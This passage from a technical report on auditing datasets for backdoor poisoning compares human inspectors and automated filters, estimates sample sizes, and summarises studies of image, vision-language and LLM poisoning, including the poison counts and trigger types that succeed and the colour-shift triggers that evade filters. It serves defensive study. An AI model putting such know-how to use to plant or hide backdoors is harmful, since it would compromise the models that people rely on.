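(1 − h)² + ρh(1 − h).

With ρ = 0 the errors are independent, and with ρ = 1 the second inspector adds no information. ρ would be 0.5 if the two always agreed on half of the images and judged the other half independently. The table applies the formula to two inspectors like the one in the running example, at a poison rate of 1%, and assumes the same correlation for clean images. A judgement is one inspector's look at one image.

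| Rule for flagging | ρ | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Images for a 95% chance of a hit | Judgements | Flags that are hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One inspector | – | 31% | 6.7% | 970 | 970 | 4.5% |
| Either flags | 0 | 52% | 12.9% | 573 | 1,146 | 3.9% |
| Either flags | 0.5 | 42% | 9.8% | 720 | 1,440 | 4.1% |
| Both flag | 0 | 10% | 0.4% | 3,146 | 6,292 | 17.7% |
| Both flag | 0.5 | 20% | 3.6% | 1,483 | 2,966 | 5.4% |

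When there are plenty of images left to inspect, the second inspector should look at different ones. Two people who each check 485 images have the same 95% chance of finding a poisoned image as one person who checks 970, whereas two people looking at the same images need at least 1,146 judgements. Showing both inspectors the same images makes more sense when the dataset is small or flagged images take a lot of work to follow up. But requiring both to flag an image reduces false alarms much less if they tend to make the same mistakes.

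*The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986), a mathematical model of industrial inspection, also found that two inspectors do better than one, but that how their answers were combined changed performance by only 5% to 10%. The differences in the table are larger because both inspectors keep the same criterion for flagging under every rule. The 1986 researchers instead chose the best rewards and penalties for each inspector, which in practice can make an inspector flag more or less readily.

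Another approach is to send only doubtful cases to a second person. See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* reports the final results of the Sandia experiment. Inspectors rejected 85% of defective parts and 35% of good ones, which gives a d′ of 1.4. Having a second inspector recheck the parts the first was unsure about did not improve accuracy.

### Web-scale datasets

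Models such as CLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions, often from web-scale datasets, can be much easier to poison than ordinary classifiers. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) added a small patch to 300 of about three million images (0.01%) and changed their captions. The attack succeeded about half the time.

The closest published example to a tint is the trigger in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, a photo filter called Nashville that changes the colours of the whole picture more strongly than a faint tint would. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the attack succeeded 79% of the time with one type of image network and 41% with another. The researchers searched only roughly for the lowest rate that worked, so a lower one might be enough.

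For models that answer questions about pictures, a backdoor seems to require more poisoned data during fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three image triggers never worked at a poison rate of 0.1%, but the backdoor could take hold at 1%. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), image triggers that had performed poorly at 1% all worked consistently at about 5%.

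The table shows the calculated effort needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one poisoned image at each of these rates. The calculation treats every trigger as a tint that the inspector from the running example flags 31% of the time, though the patches in some of these studies would be easier to see.

| Source of the poison rate | Poison rate | Images needed | Hours | Expected false alarms |
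|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BackdoorVLM* | 5% | 193 | 0.5 | 12 |
| *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* | 1% | 970 | 2.7 | 64 |
| *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (photo filter) | 0.1% | 9,708 | 27 | 648 |
| Carlini and Terzis | 0.01% | 97,100 | 270 | 6,490 |

Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker with $1,000 to spend on expired domains could control between 0.02% and 0.79% of a dataset. Those percentages correspond to samples of 48,500 and 1,230 images, respectively.

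For a given poison rate, the sample an audit needs hardly depends on dataset size. But an attacker may need a fixed number of poisoned images rather than a fixed share of the dataset. When Carlini and Terzis kept the number at 300 and varied the dataset from 50,000 to three million images, the backdoor's strength barely changed. With 75 poisoned images, the backdoor weakened only in the datasets of two and three million.

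Experiments on text had similar results. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of four sizes, giving the largest more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of language models that use software tools, also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. Its attack needed more examples, though. It never worked with fewer than 750, even when they were almost half of the data, and success was common only with about 1,000 or more.

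If k poisoned images are enough whatever the size of the dataset, the poison rate is k/N, and the auditor has to inspect a fixed share of the dataset, about 3/(kh). With k = 300 and h = 31%, that share is roughly 3.2%, or 1,600 images in a dataset of 50,000 and 97,000 in one of three million. In a dataset the size of LAION-400M, it would be about 13 million images, or 18 years of full-time work for one person. If 300 poisoned images were enough at that size, which nobody seems to have shown, random inspection would be impractical.

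The way the auditor draws the sample also matters, because poisoned images from expired domains come in clusters. Inspecting every image from a few domains is convenient but may miss the poisoned domains. Stevenson gives the standard correction, the design effect, which is 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of items drawn from each cluster and ρ now measures how similar items within a cluster are. With 20 images from each domain and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, so a sample of 1,000 images gives only about as much precision as 208 drawn independently. Drawing individual images at random avoids this loss.

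Ranking the images first can greatly reduce the work. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, researchers used a filter to rank the images in CC3M by how unusual they were, then looked through the top of the list. They noticed similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. These appeared 798 times, made up about 0.03% of the dataset, and had accidentally created a backdoor. A random sample of 1,000 images would have contained 0.3 of them on average, and a person would need to see at least two to notice the repetition.

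A similar ranking could help with tints if the filter responded to them. Suppose a dataset of three million images has a poison rate of 0.1%, and the filter places 60% of the poisoned images in the most suspicious 1%. The poison rate in that group would be 6%, and an inspector would need to check about 160 of its images for a 95% chance of catching at least one poisoned image, compared with 9,700 from the whole dataset. The 60% is an assumption, and clean images in the group might also look odd and cause more false alarms.

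### Acceptance sampling in industry

Manufacturers have long used samples to decide whether to accept a batch of goods. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes the simplest plan, in which an inspector examines n items and rejects the batch if more than a set number are defective. The design depends on the producer's risk, which is the chance of rejecting a batch of acceptable quality, and the consumer's risk, which is the chance of accepting one with an unacceptably high share of defects. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the customary values as 5% for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's. An auditor who accepted a 10% risk of missing a 1% poison rate would need to examine 746 images instead of 970.

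An industrial inspection plan can fail badly if an auditor copies it without allowing for inspectors' mistakes. CustomsMobile reproduces a US federal plan that accepts a batch if no more than 3 of 500 containers are defective. The inspector from the running example would wrongly flag about 33 of 500 images from a clean dataset, so an audit that counted flags as defects would reject almost every dataset. Counting only confirmed poisoned images would prevent this but make the plan too lenient. The plan would accept 93% of datasets with a 1% poison rate, compared with 26% if the inspector found every poisoned image.

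An audit should fail a dataset after one confirmed case, because even a single deliberately poisoned image is evidence of an attack, whereas a few defective containers may be tolerable. With a sample of 970 images and reliable follow-up, this rule would pass 5% of datasets in which 1% of images are poisoned, 22% of those with a poison rate of 0.5% and 74% of those with a rate of 0.1%.

NIST also describes sequential plans, in which the inspector decides after each item whether to stop. An auditor who follows up each flag immediately can stop at the first confirmed poisoned image. At a poison rate of 5%, this would take an average of 65 images, or about 11 minutes of inspection plus follow-up time. If the dataset is clean, the auditor still has to inspect the full sample.

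Factory defects do not depend on how the inspector chooses the sample, but an attacker who knows the sampling plan can avoid poisoning the labels or sources it covers. The auditor should therefore choose the images at random and only after receiving the dataset.

NIST quotes the statistician Ed Schilling, who compared a single sampling plan to "a lone sniper" and argued for coordinated schemes instead. Auditing one supplier repeatedly would have a similar advantage over a single audit. If a supplier delivered five large batches, each with a poison rate of 1%, checking 300 images from each would have a 60% chance of catching a poisoned image in any one batch and a 99% chance of catching one in at least one of the five.

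## Which poisoned datasets each method misses

A visual audit adds protection if people catch poisoned datasets that filters miss. Uniform colour shifts look like a promising case for audits, because researchers appear to have tested only one filter on such a shift, and it failed.

### Spectral signatures and Color Backdoor

Jiang and colleagues tested the spectral signatures filter on their own attack, Color Backdoor, using 5,000 clean and 500 tinted images from each of CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. The filter's scores for clean and tinted images showed no clear separation. The paper shows this in a chart but gives no detection rate. If the two groups' scores had been distributed identically, removing the 750 highest-scoring images would have caught only about 68 of the 500 tinted ones.

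Their explanation, taken from Nguyen and Tran, is that a small patch affects few of the network's neurons, so the poisoned images stand out, whereas a colour shift affects most neurons. They did not test this, and results for other triggers count against it. A blended pattern also covers the whole image, yet spectral signatures found 99.8% of such images in Pan and colleagues' tests. Warping an image or reducing its colour levels also alters the whole image. When Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared nine filters on twelve attacks in *SCR*, five found at least 90% of the warped images in CIFAR-10, and five found at least 96% of the images with fewer colour levels.

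Natural colour variation may be a better explanation. If clean images differ widely in the features that respond to colour, a tinted image would score about the same as a photograph taken in bluish light. This explanation is also untested, and none of the twelve attacks in the comparison used a uniform colour shift.

The comparison also shows that it is hard to predict which filter will fail. When the trigger was a reduced number of colour levels, a filter called FLARE found 2% of the poisoned images in CIFAR-10, 94% in CIFAR-100 and 99% in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Another filter, Beatrix, found 98%, 3% and almost 100% in the same three datasets.

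Yang and colleagues' filter, SCR, found at least 98% of the poisoned images in every test. It needs 30 trusted images per class, or 6,000 in total for Tiny ImageNet. SCR approximates each image's features with a blend of trusted images from the same class, then looks for a leftover difference that many images share. A uniform tint might well produce such a difference, but so might a batch of clean photographs taken at dusk. SCR normally examines only classes with an unusually strong shared difference. Without that restriction, it flagged 47% to 63% of clean images.

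### Averaging colour over a class

Jiang and colleagues describe the tinted images as having a very different colour style, so a simple check of average colour seems worth trying. No one appears to have published a test of such a check on Color Backdoor, but a calculation gives an idea of what it could do.

Assume that the average colour of clean photographs varies along the blue-yellow axis with a standard deviation of 15 units, and that the trigger shifts it by 4 units. For a single image, d′ is then 4/15, or about 0.27, so a program that flagged 10% of clean images would flag only about 16% of tinted ones.

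In the earlier example, 2,500 of the 7,250 images labelled "speed limit" are tinted, which moves the average for that label by 4 × 2,500/7,250, or 1.38 units. The standard error of that average is 15/√7,250, or 0.18 units, so the shift is 7.8 standard errors and is obvious, even though the tint is almost undetectable in a single photograph.

However, the user has to know what the average should have been. If they can only estimate it from trusted photographs of the same class, that estimate is uncertain too. The calculated shift is only 0.5 standard errors with 30 trusted images, 2.7 with 1,000, and 5.5 with 7,250.

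Comparing a class with other classes is a poor substitute for comparing it with a trusted set, because ships, frogs and traffic signs naturally differ in colour. If class averages varied with a standard deviation of 5 units, a shift of 1.38 would not stand out. The tint is also hard to detect from the tinted class alone. Mixing tinted and clean images increases the variance of their average colours by 1.6%, about one standard error, and the two groups overlap too much to form separate peaks. In a dirty-label attack, the class average is even harder to interpret, because the mislabelled pictures would change it even without a tint.

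Records of who supplied each image could help. If all 2,500 tinted images came from one contributor, their average would differ from that of the other 4,750 by a calculated 10.8 standard errors. But contributors also use different cameras and work in different places, so a difference would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove an attack.

Once a colour statistic has identified the right label, careful inspection may be unnecessary. Eight images drawn at random from the "speed limit" class would have a 97% chance of including a tinted one. If the owner could find the originals, a program could compare each image with its original.

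The statistic is much weaker for clean-label poisoning at a low rate, as in the earlier example of a class with 10% of its images tinted.

### When a trigger is also a natural feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that better statistics cannot fully solve this problem, because without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a trigger from a naturally occurring feature.

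Researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet, a large photo dataset, and left the labels correct. Models trained on the result tended to classify other animals and objects as cats when they wore a hat. Cats in hats are unusual but possible, so it is unclear why a detector should flag them. An attacker may not need to change the training data at all. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet model classify it as a tennis ball, and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to classify a picture as a deer. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that models trained on clean data have natural counterparts of most kinds of planted backdoor.

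The argument rests on examples and on the lack of a mathematical description of natural images, not on a formal proof of impossibility. It does not mean that filters are useless, only that each depends on an assumption that an attacker may be able to break. Khaddaj and colleagues identify four kinds:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean images have different features | An attacker makes the features overlap |
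| The trigger has a particular form, such as a small patch | An attacker uses another form, such as a hat |
| Poisoned images do not help a model classify clean ones | Poisoned images with correct labels may help |
| The features a model needs each appear in many clean images | Some useful features are rare |

One proposed method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be a model's average output on images with some feature after training on exactly k examples that have that feature. The feature's strength is g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of adding one more example. An effective backdoor needs a strong trigger, because the trigger has to go from having no effect on the model's output to controlling it within a limited number of poisoned images.

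To estimate these effects, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 for each of eight attacks. They removed the highest-scoring 10% of images for seven attacks and 20% for the other. After retraining, the models' accuracy on triggered images was within one percentage point of their accuracy on clean images. In one attack with 5% of the images poisoned, the assumption initially failed because a random half of the dataset already contained enough poisoned images to teach the backdoor fully, so adding one more made no difference. Using smaller subsets solved the problem.

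The method takes a lot of resources, and it always removes some images, even from a clean dataset. It also does not solve the problem of distinguishing planted features from natural ones. If nearly all the snowplough photographs in a clean dataset were bluish, the tint could be a strong feature even though nobody planted it.

### What people know about photographs

Human audits also rely on an assumption, that inspectors know how photographs normally look. Nguyen and Tran's participants noticed slightly bent road signs this way. Inspectors also know that shadows should match the light, that shirts are often white and that a stop sign should not be labelled "speed limit". Most filters do not use this knowledge directly.

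Inspectors' knowledge of how things normally look helps only if the attacker's picture conflicts with it. A dog in a harness and a blue tint on a snowy street at dusk both look normal, and people could not tell painted harnesses from real ones. Khaddaj and colleagues suggest that more careful editing could make their hats look natural even to a human. Inspectors also know less about what to expect from unfamiliar kinds of image, such as microscope slides with an unknown stain, although consistent lighting could partly make up for this.

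The limit applies to what can be learned from the images alone. An earlier copy of the photograph without the tint can show that someone altered the picture, even if the altered version looks natural. This is a strong reason to follow up flagged images, whether a person or a program flagged them. Earlier copies cannot help with a backdoor like the tennis ball, where nobody altered anything.

### People and filters on the same kinds of poison

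Whether the attacker mislabels the poisoned images has a large effect on which method works. The professionals in Zeng and colleagues' study caught most dirty-label images but few clean-label ones, while spectral signatures showed the opposite pattern in some of Khaddaj and colleagues' tests. Models retrained after spectral signatures filtered the data classified only 13% to 14% of triggered images correctly in two dirty-label attacks at a poison rate of 5%, but over 85% in two clean-label attacks that followed Turner and colleagues' method.

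That seems like a good reason to combine inspectors with a filter, although a second filter could catch much of what the first one misses. Inverse self-paced learning, which looks for images that do not help a model classify the rest, restored accuracy on triggered images to at least 82% in seven of the eight attacks and to 71% in the other.

For activation clustering, the poisoned share of a class may matter more than the overall poison rate. The method found nothing when Tamang poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with a white square. Half of the target class was poisoned, and a plausible but unconfirmed explanation is that this was too large a share for the method to flag. At the same poison rate in a set of small chest X-rays, only 28% of the target class was poisoned, and clustering found more than 99% of the altered images. An inspector could see a bright square in either dataset, and a higher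 poison rate would make it easier to find.

People may also have an advantage when an attacker uses cover images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. These can teach a model to respond to the trigger only in pictures of one class, which makes the attack harder for many filters to detect. In CIFAR-100, five of the nine filters that Yang and colleagues compared found less than 4% of the poisoned images in such an attack. In the CIFAR-10 version, 2% of the images were poisoned and another 3% were cover images. If the trigger were a tint, the cover images would raise the share of tinted pictures from 2% to 5%, making the attack easier for a person to discover.

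Most filters detect poisoned images by their effect on a model, while a person looks for signs of alteration. Gao and colleagues suggest that Telltale missed about 3% of the images in two attacks because some of them did not contribute to the backdoor and so behaved like clean images. Leaving them in may be harmless for that model, but they are still evidence of an attack, and another model trained on the same data might learn from them. An inspector could notice a clumsy tint even if it had failed to create a backdoor.

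### Methods that combine people and software

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Just a little human intelligence feedback!*, use people to recognise objects instead of triggers. Their method, LABOR:

1. Trains an ordinary classifier on the suspect images and labels.
2. Sorts the same images into clusters by appearance, without using the labels.
3. Asks a person to look at up to 20 images from each cluster and name it.
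4. Removes every image for which the classifier's answer differs from the cluster's name.

A stop sign with a hidden trigger should join the other stop signs in step 2, while the classifier calls it a speed-limit sign, so the person never has to see the trigger. If 80% of a cluster's images belong to one class, the calculated chance that most of 15 random images come from that class is 99.6%. Naming ten clusters this way for CIFAR-10 takes only 150 images. The 99.6% figure assumes that people recognise every picture correctly, and Luo and colleagues report no trial with participants.

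With 500 images poisoned by a white square, LABOR cut the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.7% to 11.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.3 percentage points. It also worked against warping and a faint trigger that differs from image to image. But it removed 5,253 images from CIFAR-10, at least 4,753 of them clean. When the poison rate rose from 1% to 7%, there were 3,000 more poisoned images, but LABOR removed only about 2,000 more images. It may therefore have missed many poisoned images, though the attack success rate still fell to about 10%.

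Luo and colleagues did not test LABOR against a colour shift. It should work against Color Backdoor, whose poisoned images have false labels, as long as it clusters images by object rather than by colour. It cannot detect clean-label poisoning, because the cluster's name and the classifier's output match. The researchers recommend adding ASSET for those attacks.

People can also inspect the trained model. In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) used software to change test images until a suspect classifier, combined with a noise-removal step, gave different answers. In poisoned classifiers, these changes often produced patches of colour that resembled the hidden trigger. Fifteen people with a computer science background, split into three groups of five, judged whether each of 50 classifiers was poisoned. The group shown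 these images was right 89% of the time. A group shown images made using the classifier without the noise-removal step scored 68%, and a group shown maps of the areas important to the classifier's decision scored 52%.

The groups were small, and the triggers were local patches. Sun and colleagues say their method does not directly apply to photo filters, blending or warping. With a black-and-white trigger on a classifier of pandas and aeroplanes, the images showed no clear patches of colour, because pandas are normally black and white. A tint that resembles daylight could be even harder to recognise. The method can warn the owner to look for poisoned training images, but it cannot identify which ones are poisoned.

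Sun and colleagues argue that a human is essential because an attacker could design a trigger to fool any automatic detector. But the painted harnesses show that attackers can also fool people. Combining human and automatic checks is most useful when the same trick is unlikely to fool both.

### Results by type of poison

The table combines results from separate experiments, so the exact triggers and images differ between columns. The figures for people are the shares of poisoned images they flagged, or would flag, from the picture alone. Most of these tests had far more poisoned images than a real audit would. For the uniform shifts, the range comes from the earlier calculation for 8 added units of blue and a 10% false-alarm rate.

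Results given for nine filters come from Yang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. In these results, a filter counts as successful if it found at least 80% of the poisoned images, regardless of how many clean images it wrongly flagged. One filter wrongly flagged 20% of clean images on average. The poison rates are those used in the filter tests, or assumed where there was no test.

In the last column, people count as catching the poison if they flagged more than half of the poisoned images or if the labels are false. The second rule is based on dirty-label tests with other triggers, in which professionals caught 89% of the poisoned images, so entries that depend on it count as calculated. Colour vision matters most when the labels are correct, but the rows for colour triggers with correct labels contain no measurements.

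| Trigger | Labels | Poison rate | People, from the picture | Successful filters | Caught by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | False | 1% | 91% (measured) | 5 of 9 (measured) | Both (measured) |
| White patch | False | 10% | 91% (measured) | 0 of 2 (measured) | People (measured) |
| Blended pattern | False | 1% | 99% (measured) | 8 of 9 (measured) | Both (measured) |
| Warping | False | 5% | 58% to 61% (measured) | 5 of 9 (measured) | Both (measured) |
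| Fewer colour levels | False | 1% | 49% and 86% in two tests (measured) | 6 of 9 (measured) | Both (calculated) |
| Uniform colour shift | False | 5% | 20% to 56% (calculated) | 0 of 1 (measured) | People (calculated) |
| Uniform colour shift | Correct | 1% | 20% to 56% (calculated) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fewer levels of blue | Correct | 1% | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Faint patterns | Correct | 1% | Under 14% (measured) | 6 or 7 of 9 (measured) | Filters (measured) |
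| Natural-looking object or attribute | Correct | 1% | 42%, no better than chance (measured) | 5 of 9 (measured) | Filters (measured) |
| No visible trigger, features made to overlap | Correct | 12.5% of the class | Unknown | 0 of 1 in most tests (measured) | Possibly neither (unknown) |
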